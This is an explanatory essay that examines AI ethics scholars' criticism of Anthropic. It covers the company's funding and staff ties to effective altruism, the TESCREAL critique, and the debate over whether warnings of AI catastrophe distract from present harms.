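# AI ethics scholars' critique of Anthropic as an effective-altruist safety lab

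## The critics and Anthropic's ties to effective altruism

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, describes itself as an AI safety and research company. Dario Amodei, formerly vice president of research at OpenAI, founded it in 2021 with his sister Daniela. According to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021), at least nine other OpenAI employees went with them. The company says its purpose is to prevent harm from powerful AI. Some scholars in AI ethics, the field that studies harms AI causes to people now, such as bias, labour exploitation and environmental damage, do not accept that account. They argue that Anthropic's concern with future catastrophe comes from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, and from longtermism, a philosophy that many effective altruists hold. They also argue that talk of "safety"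 in this sense draws attention away from damage already under way.

Parts of this critique could be right even if others are wrong, but much of it starts from the claim that Anthropic and the effective altruism movement are closely connected. That claim is the easiest to check.

### The critics

Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020. *Deep Unlearning* (Democracy Now!, 2026) reports that Google fired her over a paper on the financial and environmental costs of large language models and their tendency to promote racism. Google said at the time that it had accepted her resignation. She later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which does research independently of the large technology companies, and she is a 2026 laureate of the Right Livelihood Award. Her criticism extends beyond effective altruism. In *Timnit Gebru*, an interview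 by Satyanarayana (2026), she called her own field "corporate-driven and sloppy" and wanted research incentives separated from both corporations and the military.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", the paper that led to Gebru's departure. She and the sociologist Alex Hanna also wrote *The AI Con* (2025), a book against AI hype. Bender argues from linguistics that a language model learns patterns in the form of text, so its fluency is not evidence that it understands anything. Someone who holds that view has little reason to fear that bigger language models will one day overpower humanity. They also have some reason to ask who profits from that fear.

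Émile Torres is a philosopher who once worked within longtermism and now writes against it. Torres and Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven ideologies, including effective altruism and longtermism, that they say drive the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Torres also campaigns against these ideologies, and in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (2026) describes founding an "anti-TESCREAL institute" and hoping to win over young progressives newly elected to Congress.

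### Effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good with money and careers. It took shape about fifteen years ago, and much of its early work was comparing charities. GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky co-founded in 2007, estimates how much good a donation does at different charities and publishes its reasoning.

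Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. It rests on two premises: that people who do not yet exist matter morally, and that there could be an enormous number of them. Longtermists use these premises to argue for reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In 2013, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that if the Earth could support 10^16 future lives, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point (10^-8) would save a hundred million lives in expectation. Critics object that almost any harm to people alive today looks small beside such a figure.

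Ties to effective altruism don't necessarily imply ties to longtermism, although critics often treat them as if they do. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told the news agency AFP that AI safety now gets the most emphasis in the movement but that global health and development has received much more of its money for many years (eNCA, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026).

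AI safety, broadly defined, is research on preventing harm from AI systems, including the harm done by a biased hiring program, so AI ethics and AI safety did not have to become rival camps. But the two fields drew on different people. AI ethics grew in the late 2010s partly out of audits of products already on sale. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Gebru found that commercial face-analysis programs misidentified the gender of darker-skinned women up to 35 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for lighter-skinned men. AI safety in the narrower sense, research on severe risks from more capable future systems, owed more to philosophers and online discussion groups, and effective altruist donors funded a good deal of it.

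The quarrel became very public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by the investor Jaan Tallinn, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots" in support. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors rejected the letter, saying that it focused on imagined harms instead of harms from systems already in use, and they blamed longtermism for this.

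### Money

Money, friendship and shared employers give one group an opportunity to influence another. Showing that it actually did so requires identifying a decision that would have gone differently without those ties.

In early 2021 Dario Amodei sought investment from Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped create Skype and had funded AI safety projects for years, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026). Tallinn led the Series A, Anthropic's first funding round. Anthropic (2021) and AI Business both reported that the round raised $124 million and that its other investors included Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main donors behind Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which has directed more than $8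 billion since 2014 to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and the effective altruism community.

The second round, a Series B of $580 million, was much larger. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then the public face of effective altruism, led the round and seems to have supplied most of the money. Anthropic also listed Tallinn again, along with two of Bankman-Fried's close colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that Bankman-Fried paid $500 million for 8 percent of the company in 2021, whereas Anthropic announced the round in April 2022. If this is the same money, as seems likely from the amounts, FTX supplied about 86 percent of the Series B and about 71 percent of the $704 million Anthropic raised across both rounds. The announcements do not give Tallinn's or Moskovitz's individual contributions.

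The early financial tie was large and is well documented, but it did not last in that form. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The bankruptcy estate agreed to sell two-thirds of its Anthropic stake for $884 million and then sold the rest, for about $1.3 billion in all, according to Haqshanas in *FTX Estate Sells Off Remaining Anthropic Holdings Amid Bankruptcy Proceedings*. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, cites a spokesperson as saying that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their shares into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. By the time Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its largest private investors reportedly included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and several venture capital firms, none of which is generally associated with longtermism.

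Tallinn's case shows the risk of inferring influence from a list of investors. His Anthropic stake made him a billionaire. *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) reports that he nonetheless told the BBC in December 2026 that the training of AI models "needs to stop". Anthropic continues to train them. Leading the company's first funding round has evidently not given him a veto over its main activity, though it may have mattered in 2021 that the lead investor had these worries.

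### People

The personal ties predate the company. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, has recalled that when he and Amodei were doctoral students, they shared a car to a fellowship event and spent the ride discussing which charities could do the most good. Pollard treats this as something of a founding legend. It shows that they were interested in effective altruism's central question, not that they belonged to any group.

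The fullest account of what followed is a *New York Times* investigation of 5 November 2026, which traced Amodei's involvement with GiveWell to 2008. *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) gives a hostile summary of its findings, but the main facts do not depend on Shultz's opinion. In 2010 Amodei wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog about whether to give $10,000 to a group that worked against tuberculosis in adults or one that vaccinated African children. He leaned at first towards the tuberculosis group because he judged an adult's death to be two or three times worse than an infant's. The post, which concerns global health and not AI, is a clear example of early effective altruism. Amodei was also among the first fifty people to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give away at least a tenth of one's income.

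Karnofsky connects the charity work with the AI work. He befriended Amodei and by the mid-2010s shared a group house in San Francisco with both siblings, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article carried by To Vima. Amodei advised Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky then ran, on technical questions about AI. Karnofsky married Daniela Amodei in 2017, and their wedding website described the couple as "both excited about effective altruism". He joined Anthropic in January 2025. The *Times* also reported that other future co-founders took a strong interest in the movement when they lived together in a San Francisco house. This is weaker evidence, since such interest was common among people their age in the city.

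Others have followed Karnofsky from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic. Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy and came to lead the team that examined its basic assumptions about AI. An early summary of the hypotheses under study was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains that his new job was to help design Claude's character and the constitution that describes it. Amanda Askell, an early employee who also works on the constitution, is another early signatory of the giving pledge. Their personal convictions could plausibly influence the product through their work, which makes these ties more relevant than a shared house.

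Another tie is through Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the ordinary shareholders with formal power to help choose the company's board. In 2025 its members included Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a well-known administrator in the movement, and two people with past links to GiveWell. Their membership alone does not show whether Robinson or the other trustees ever used the position to steer the company towards the movement's priorities.

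### Giving

On 18 November 2026 Anthropic sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The listing made a set of charitable promises worth very large sums on paper. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes 2026) sets out the terms of these promises, and the table restates the estimates at the offer price so that they can be compared.

| Source of the gift | Terms | Value at $83 a share | How firm it is |
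|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company | about $70 billion | Shares already contributed; no timetable for paying out |
| Employees' pledges | About half the staff take part | about $20 billion | Most holders cannot sell for up to 180 days |
| Company match | Three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff, one for one for newer staff | about $46 billion | Depends on the employees' pledges |
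| Founders' pledge | 80% of the personal equity of seven co-founders | about $112 billion | Not legally binding |

The founders' figure is easy to verify. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each holds about 240 million shares, and 80 percent of seven such holdings at $83 a share is just under $112 billion. The figure is also the least certain in the table, because Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its filing, and the founders have yet to settle the recipients, amounts or timing.

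The habit of giving on this scale probably comes from effective altruism. *Effective Altruism's big payday* (Stock, 2026) cites a former employee who remembers an interviewer asking whether he would commit two-thirds of his equity to charity. He could not tell whether the job depended on his answer. If that was ever normal practice, Anthropic was selecting staff for a distinctly EA trait, but this is one man's recollection of the company's early days.

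Claims about where the money will go are still mostly inference. Some employees have reportedly suggested that they will donate to organisations close to the movement, and Pollard found that some observers expect such groups to see the biggest increases. The gifts announced so far, however, would be hard to justify by GiveWell's standards. Anthropic has pledged $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank, a winter shelter, the local charity GLIDE and a firefighters' toy programme. The US treasury secretary has said that at least one co-founder will give to Trump Accounts, a government savings scheme for children.

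### The denials

Anthropic's leaders have kept their distance from effective altruism in public. Dario Amodei said in a 2023 podcast interview that he did not consider himself an effective altruist, though he was "very sympathetic to a lot of it". His sister went further in *Wired* in 2025, saying that she was no expert on effective altruism, that she did not "identify with that terminology", and that her impression was that the term was a bit outdated. Askell told the magazine that she had met effective altruists at the company but that the movement was "not a theme of the organization".

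Some of the sharpest reactions came from effective altruists themselves. They pointed to the pledges, the early investors, the trust and the wedding website, and argued that the *Wired* remarks were evasive about things anyone could look up. One wrote that this made it harder to trust the company to act honestly later, when more was at stake. An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist partly defended his colleagues. He said that a journalist looking for damaging quotations is hard to handle, and that the company is far closer to the movement than almost any other large firm but far less close than an actual EA organisation. But he too thought that the quotations, taken alone, were misleading.

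A person can drop a label in good faith, and Dario Amodei's 2023 answer fairly describes someone who shares many of effective altruism's ideas without wanting to belong to the movement. Daniela Amodei's claim to be no expert is much harder to believe, because her husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded GiveWell. Both siblings had obvious reasons to distance themselves from the movement after the FTX fraud, and by 2026 they had another reason to do so. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that they obtained a memo by a political adviser to President Trump, which was then circulating in the White House. The memo names both siblings and Karnofsky and labels their connections "The Anthropic knot".

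The memo relies on many of the same facts as the AI ethics scholars but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Its author writes that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline", and Trump's allies accuse groups tied to the movement of pushing for tougher regulation of AI. Gebru and Torres argue that the movement is one of the forces driving companies to build AGI. Effective altruists are also divided, and some of them are among Anthropic's fiercest opponents. The record of who funded, married and hired whom is consistent with both accounts, so showing that the movement shaped Anthropic requires evidence from what the company decided and built.

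## The argument that effective altruism shapes what Anthropic builds

Gebru and Torres look for that evidence in the history of the big AI companies and the reasons their founders gave. Gebru described this history in a 2023 conversation with Torres, published by Truthdig as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* In her account, Elon Musk and Peter Thiel helped fund DeepMind, which set out to create AGI. When Google bought DeepMind, Musk and others became alarmed and founded OpenAI to do the same thing more openly. OpenAI "wasn't effective altruists enough" for some of its staff, who left and founded Anthropic with hundreds of millions of dollars from wealthy believers.

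The general argument has four steps:

1. Rich people who believe that AGI could save or destroy humanity pay for AI research and AI companies.
2. Researchers go where the money is, and a fringe idea becomes a normal one.
3. People who think AGI is coming anyway conclude that they have a duty to build it first, before someone less careful does.
4. Several groups reach this conclusion about each other, and they race in the name of safety.

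This argument allows that everyone involved could be sincere, but Gebru gave a harsher version in November 2026. Speaking to Duran (2026) in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, she described a "coded message" from the companies and their backers that AGI will bring utopia if "we, the good guys" control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She thought they were repeating it more loudly as OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to sell shares and sought defence contracts. Whether or not the warnings are marketing, her point is that the companies use them only to argue about who should own AGI, never to justify not building it. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, similarly interprets fear of the apocalypse as driving people to develop AGI first.

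### The TESCREAL paper

The theory behind the argument is in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which Gebru and Torres published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. They asked which ideologies drive the attempt to build AGI. According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary, also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they read what leading figures in the AGI movement wrote, collected investigative reporting on projects and money, and drew on historical work about eugenics and transhumanism. These methods can show where ideas came from and who paid whom, but not how much slower AI development would have been without the ideas.

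The acronym began as a way to save space. Torres told Truthdig that Bostrom alone had ties to nearly every ideology on the list, and that spelling this out for each person made the paper unmanageable. Besides effective altruism and longtermism, the seven are:

- **Transhumanism**: people should use technology to enhance themselves radically. Torres calls this the "backbone" of the bundle.
- **Extropianism**: the first organised transhumanist movement, from the early 1990s.
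- **Singularitarianism**: an AI will improve itself until it far exceeds human intelligence.
- **Cosmism**, in its modern form: humans or their successors should colonise space and re-engineer the universe.
- **Rationalism**: a community founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that tries to reason and decide better.

Gebru and Torres argue that all seven ideologies descend from eugenics. The first wave of eugenics, beginning with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century, tried to change populations over generations by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others. The second wave came with genetic engineering, which promised to alter people within a single generation. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, which Gebru and Torres say gave rise to the wish to build a superior machine intelligence. Gebru said she was surprised by how direct the link was.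 She found it in Ben Goertzel, a cosmist and an author of an early book on AGI, who in her reading wants to create AGI to create post-humans.

Most of this argument is about the field rather than Anthropic. It involves the company mainly through its funders. Jaiswal's summary lists three of them, Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried, among the bundle's wealthy supporters, along with Musk, Thiel and the investor Marc Andreessen. The argument also applies to Anthropic's product, because Gebru and Torres think nobody should build systems like Claude.

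### Systems with no defined task

Their engineering objection is that a system meant to do anything is "unscoped". Without a stated purpose, nobody can design tests to establish what people should and shouldn't use it for. They urge researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols.

Suppose a developer builds a speech recogniser for Welsh. The input is Welsh speech and the right output is the speaker's words. Testers can record people of different ages and accents, in quiet and noisy rooms, and count the errors for each group. They can then set a maximum error rate and warn buyers against uses where even rare mistakes would be serious, such as court transcripts.

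Researchers including Hilke Schellmann and Mona Sloane did something similar with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. According to London Freelance Branch's *Don't Whisper it*, about 1 percent of its transcripts contained invented phrases or whole sentences, and 38 percent of these inventions were harmful, for example because they added violence. The researchers found no inventions in smaller tests of competing products. Whisper's defined task let outsiders count its failures by checking transcripts against the recordings, though it didn't make Whisper safe.

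A general chatbot has no equivalent of the recording. One person may ask it to draft a lease, another to explain a blood test and a third to comfort them after a death. A frank answer that suits the person with the blood test could hurt the one who is grieving. Developers can test for a particular danger, such as help with making weapons, but they can't infer much from a good result about how the chatbot will handle the lease.

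The objection is right that nobody can certify a general system for every use. It goes too far if it means that nobody can test such a system at all, since a hospital could test a chatbot for one job much as it would test a speech recogniser. This part of the critique applies to Claude as much as to its rivals, and it would hold even if the paper's whole history of eugenics were wrong. Some people at Anthropic share part of the worry. Carlsmith, for example, expects that researchers will increasingly struggle to evaluate the output of advanced AI directly.

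### From money to a race

The funding claim is the easiest to support, at least for Anthropic's first two rounds, but it is less clear what the money bought. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a reading list from Gebru's institute, DAIR, points to a $665 million gift to the Future of Life Institute, which was behind the 2023 pause letter. Some of the money behind these ideas has therefore gone to people trying to stop the AI race. Gebru counts the letter as part of the same cycle, because Musk signed it and then announced an AI company of his own. This is a fair point about Musk, but it works less well for the Future of Life Institute, which doesn't build competing models.

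Gebru's evidence that research follows money is her own experience. She recalled that ten years earlier AI researchers could laugh at talk of existential risk and avoid the people who believed in it, but that by 2023 they had to accept the idea or deal with its backers. Her claim is plausible but hard to measure, and people also act on conviction without any help from donors. Fortune (2024) reported that a safety researcher had left OpenAI to do basically the same job at Anthropic, and suggested that a reputation for safety was becoming an advantage in hiring. This partly supports the critics' case, since a company that attracts worried researchers can use their talent to build stronger models.

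The best evidence that people feel a duty to build AGI first comes from Carlsmith. He thinks the only remaining defence for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else may build it otherwise, which is a very clear statement of Gebru's third step. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) also describes companies and investors presenting AGI as an ethical obligation, but its examples are OpenAI and Andreessen, who wrote that slowing AI down would lead to deaths.

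However, this sense of duty doesn't need longtermism. Gebru remembers someone telling her, more than ten years before, that even a minuscule chance of a hostile superintelligence outweighed everything else because so many people could live in the future. She thought this longtermist argument was ridiculous. Carlsmith, by contrast, thinks the technology has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, a risk that would alarm even someone who cared only about people alive today. Brennan makes the same point about the wider movement in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, arguing that people who worry about AI generally expect it soon, so their real disagreement with Torres is about facts. If they are wrong about AI, the mistake is mostly in their forecast rather than their moral philosophy.

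AI companies have an obvious financial reason to race each other. Anthropic sells general chatbots and coding tools much like those of rivals whose leaders hold quite different views about the far future. If effective altruism decided what the company built, its products would probably be more distinctive. Anthropic differs more clearly in the limits it sets. Scharpf (2026) notes in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* that in 2026 Anthropic refused Pentagon demands to drop its guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, while OpenAI rushed to sign. But plenty of people with no interest in effective altruism would have refused too.

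### Objections to the theory

An idea's ancestry doesn't show that it is false. Galton also helped to found modern statistics, and DAIR's reading list includes an article on how eugenics shaped that field, yet AI ethics researchers still rightly use statistics to measure bias. Ancestry alone doesn't discredit work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, either. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) records that some AI ethics researchers think the ideologies' influence undermines the moral and intellectual legitimacy of that work.

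In addition to their argument about descent, Gebru and Torres say that the old prejudices survive in these communities. Torres cites leading longtermists who approvingly quoted Charles Murray, a writer known for his claims about race and IQ. Such attitudes would matter a great deal in people who design widely used software, but none of the examples they gave Truthdig involves Anthropic's staff. To connect the prejudice to Claude, someone would need to show that the model treats some groups worse because of its makers' beliefs rather than flaws in the internet text that every large model learns from.

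Effective altruism also has other sources. Scharpf, an economist trained in international development, traces its methods to welfare economics and to the randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes by Michael Kremer, Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee, who won a Nobel Prize in 2019. Dario Amodei's early interest in tuberculosis and vaccines fits that history much better than it fits cosmism.

In "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, argue that the acronym groups philosophies with mutually exclusive tenets and that Gebru and Torres end up with a left-wing conspiracy theory. Hughes and Sennesh are futurists themselves, but they aren't simply defending Silicon Valley. In Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), they discussed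 an alternative to "bourgeois futurism".

Brennan, writing in a magazine with ties to effective altruism, gives the example of Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research indefinitely, and Andreessen, who thinks that delay kills people. Brennan concedes that they share assumptions an outsider would find strange, such as that AI will soon transform the world and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. The acronym is useful for pointing out these shared assumptions. But Brennan thinks Torres is wrong to treat everyone who accepts one of the ideas as if they accepted the rest, since an effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to become post-human.

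In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Torres answers that the quarrels are "family disputes" within a secular religion that has shaped all the major AI companies. This may describe the culture well, but it doesn't explain much about Anthropic in particular, because a theory that covers both the people who want to stop AI and the people who want to speed it up can't predict which of the two Anthropic will do.

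### Restraint from inside

Effective altruists who work at Anthropic reply differently. They argue that powerful AI would arrive without the company and that careful people can do some good there. Carlsmith makes this case with many reservations. He thinks a leading AI company can demonstrate good ways to test for danger, share credible evidence of risk and support regulation, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do so. He feels worse about a world without Anthropic than about the present one, but he is less sure than he would like to be that the company does more good than harm, and he accepts that it adds to the AI race. He also writes that Anthropic has a serious chance of causing human extinction or playing an important part in it, and that a wiser world would not allow any company to build superintelligence with current knowledge.

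This is a reasonable argument for taking a job, but a weaker defence of the company, because it depends on what rivals would have done without Anthropic, which nobody can observe. It is also hard to say when the argument would stop applying. In an interview quoted in the comments under Carlsmith's post, Holden Karnofsky, speaking for himself, said he couldn't name a level of AI capability at which he would halt. If the danger were unclear, he would ask what a pause could accomplish, including whether other companies would stop too. As long as they wouldn't, this reasoning can justify carrying on, which is Gebru's complaint.

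Carlsmith provisionally decided to accept Anthropic shares as part of his pay, although he acknowledged that staff could lose a lot of money by putting safety ahead of sales.

### Critics inside the safety movement

Gebru distrusts Anthropic because she thinks it acts on its founders' beliefs, while some of the people most worried about existential risk distrust it because they think it has stopped doing so. After early conversations with Dario Amodei, Moskovitz and others believed that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capability. But in March 2024 the company released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as an advance on the best existing models. Some employees have since said that holding back was a priority at the time but never an explicit commitment.

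These critics also accuse Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills and of weakening its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it must have before it develops more capable models. Carlsmith lists the policy revisions among the controversies, along with secret agreements that stopped former staff from criticising the company.

Gebru wants regulators to treat AI companies like any other business, with rules on labour and on the data they take, and she wants researchers to build smaller systems for particular jobs. The safety critics instead want commitments that Anthropic can't quietly revise, and many of them want to halt the most advanced AI development. If they are right that Anthropic drops its safety promises when they become expensive, then commercial pressure explains its recent decisions better than longtermism does, which is a problem for Gebru's account.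 She could still be right about 2021, when belief in AI catastrophe helped the founders raise money and hire people.

### Moral laundering

Scharpf's main charge, published in *Fortune* on 5 December 2026, is that Silicon Valley uses effective altruism for "moral laundering". She says rich technologists take an old idea from development economics, fund it heavily, and use the promise of future giving to excuse reckless ways of getting rich. Bankman-Fried is her clearest example. She calls Anthropic a paradox because it stood up to the Pentagon and then devoted more than 90 pages of its share prospectus to warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

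This claim is hard to reconcile with Gebru's. If effective altruism is a cover for what the company would have done anyway, it has little influence on what the company builds. The prospectus is also weak evidence of laundering, because American securities law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks. Better evidence would be a regulator, customer or journalist who went easier on Anthropic because its founders had promised to give their money away, but Scharpf doesn't name one.

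## The argument that "safety" distracts from present harms

Scharpf's charge of laundering depends on what Anthropic's founders promise to do with their money. Bender and Gebru object to the company's much more frequent warnings that AI could cause a catastrophe. They think these warnings help AI companies whether or not the people who give them are sincere.

The complaint combines three claims. The advertising claim is that people will pay more for a machine if they hear that it could end civilisation. The attention claim is that talk of extinction takes time and money away from addressing the harms AI is causing now. The capture claim is that the warnings lead lawmakers to favour rules that suit the companies over holding them liable under existing law. Critics often make all three claims at once, but evidence for one doesn't establish the others. A survey of the public, for example, can't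 show how the warnings affect Congress or why customers buy Claude.

### What Bender and Gebru said in 2026

Bender argued in a BBC article, which her university publicised in May, that AI companies' warnings both advertise their products and divert attention from present harms. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her as calling the warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". She paraphrases the companies as telling people to "look over here" and "never mind the environmental destruction and the labour exploitation". According to an extract in Information for Practice's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*, industry leaders respond that they are only warning about an inevitable future and that safety is a top priority now as well as later.

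She spoke again on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. According to KIRO 7's *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026), she feared that the money going into AI would buy influence over officials and turn debates about regulation towards hypothetical dangers. She wanted lawmakers to listen to people who live near data centres, or who lose work "because their boss says a machine can do their job".

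*The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) reports Gebru's view that technology leaders are selling "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent while lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation", so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws. She called this "regulatory capture" on 1 October, two days after Amodei and other technology executives joined President Trump at the White House to sign an AI safety accord with voluntary standards.

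Only the Gebru interview applies the charge to Anthropic's chief executive, and his name, like Musk's and Sam Altman's, comes from the programme's introduction rather than her quoted words. In November the reporter mentioned Anthropic, but Bender's quoted remarks did not, and her quoted remarks in May name no company. Both women are criticising an industry, so how well the criticism fits Anthropic depends on the company's own record.

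### Warnings as advertising

In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that warnings of AI catastrophe serve as advertising for AI companies. He borrows the term "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who uses it for criticism that feeds on and adds to hype. Seymour's example is Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could drive humanity extinct. Evan Hubinger, who still works there, publicly supported Coxon and put the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade. Seymour asks why a company would let a senior employee say this. He argues that such warnings also promote the company's work as immensely important and deserving of enormous investment.

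The blogger Scott Alexander, who has long been sympathetic to AI safety, replied to these theories in October. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), he argues that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half of the researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would result in "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment," and 72 percent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

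Alexander also shows that Amodei's worry predates Anthropic. In October 2013, when Amodei didn't work in technology, he took part in a debate with Yudkowsky and others about how to deal with the danger from superintelligence. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglect safety. Others have risked money to give similar warnings. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

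This is enough to reject the idea that Anthropic invented the danger to sell Claude, but it doesn't show that the danger is real. Müller and Spielkamp point out in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that expert surveys about events with no precedent collect personal judgments. Researchers who fear AI may also be more willing to answer questions about it. But Alexander's argument only requires the forecasts to be common outside the companies, not to be right.

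His evidence is much weaker against Seymour, who accepts that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say, because a sincere warning can still be good publicity. Evidence that it is would be customers or investors who paid more because of it. Investors are more likely to have done so, because they have to rely on a forecast of how important AI will become, whereas a business can try Claude on its own work before paying for it. For now, the claim that the warnings work as advertising is a reasonable guess about investors, with little direct evidence.

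### Attention and money

Political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested the attention claim more directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They showed people different accounts of AI's risks in three online experiments, which had more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a Zurich research initiative. People who had just read dramatic warnings of doom remained highly concerned about problems AI is already causing. Gilardi concluded that the public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

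The result is good evidence of what readers care about immediately after reading a warning. But Bender is more worried about regulators, and a senator who cares about biased hiring software can still spend the month's only hearing on bioweapons.

A study from late 2023 comes closer to that problem. Its author, who worked in AI governance and wrote for an effective altruist audience, admitted to being closer to the safety camp than the ethics camp. Extinction risk had received a burst of publicity that spring, including from the pause letter. If the attention claim were true, present harms should have lost ground afterwards, so the author looked for losses in five places.

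- **Policy.** The Biden administration's executive order on AI in October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Britain's AI Safety Summit the following month pointed the other way, since three of its four roundtables on risk were related to existential risk.
- **Searches.** The author used Google data from January 2022 onwards and tried to separate the effect of interest in extinction from that of interest in AI generally. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about extinction went with a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright, but with a rise of 0.4 in searches for Bender. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.
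- **Followers.** AI ethics advocates seem to have gained Twitter followers faster during and after the publicity than before it.
- **Funding.** The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, a rise from about $330,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023 ten philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.
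- **Environmentalism.** Concern about climate change doesn't seem to have stopped rich countries from reducing air pollution, though pollution might have fallen faster without it.

The author called each kind of evidence weak but thought that together they gave some reason to doubt the claim that "safety" draws attention away from present harms. The search model leaves out other causes that could affect both topics. "Copyright" is also too broad a search term to reveal much about AI disputes such as the one over Anthropic's use of pirated books. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so grants from August 2023 may reflect earlier priorities. Rising budgets also can't show how much faster they would have risen if nobody had mentioned extinction.

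The study also predates President Trump's revocation of the executive order in January 2025 and companies' much louder warnings in 2026. The attention claim could have been false in 2023 and become true since, but the critics haven't produced measurements showing that it has.

AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decision-making, takes a position between the camps. In its position paper, Müller and Spielkamp say that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously and accepts that future people matter, but they object to making AGI the sole focus. They argue that work on today's systems and research on later dangers could inform each other, but not once longtermists rely on calculations like Bostrom's, because no violation of anyone's rights today can outweigh the result. They also think longtermists neglect slower routes to disaster, such as human rights abuses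 eroding democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against any serious threat.

This argument is better than the claim that people can't worry about two things at once, because it explains why one kind of reasoning about the future would always crowd out concern for present harms. But it applies only to people who reason that way, and Carlsmith's double-digit estimate is alarming even without that reasoning.

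Müller and Spielkamp also cite funding figures, including $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. That sum is large compared with the Ford grants, but it is a loss to AI ethics only if Moskovitz and Tuna would have been willing to fund AI ethics instead. Their record suggests they would more likely have funded malaria nets or animal welfare.

### What Anthropic lobbies for

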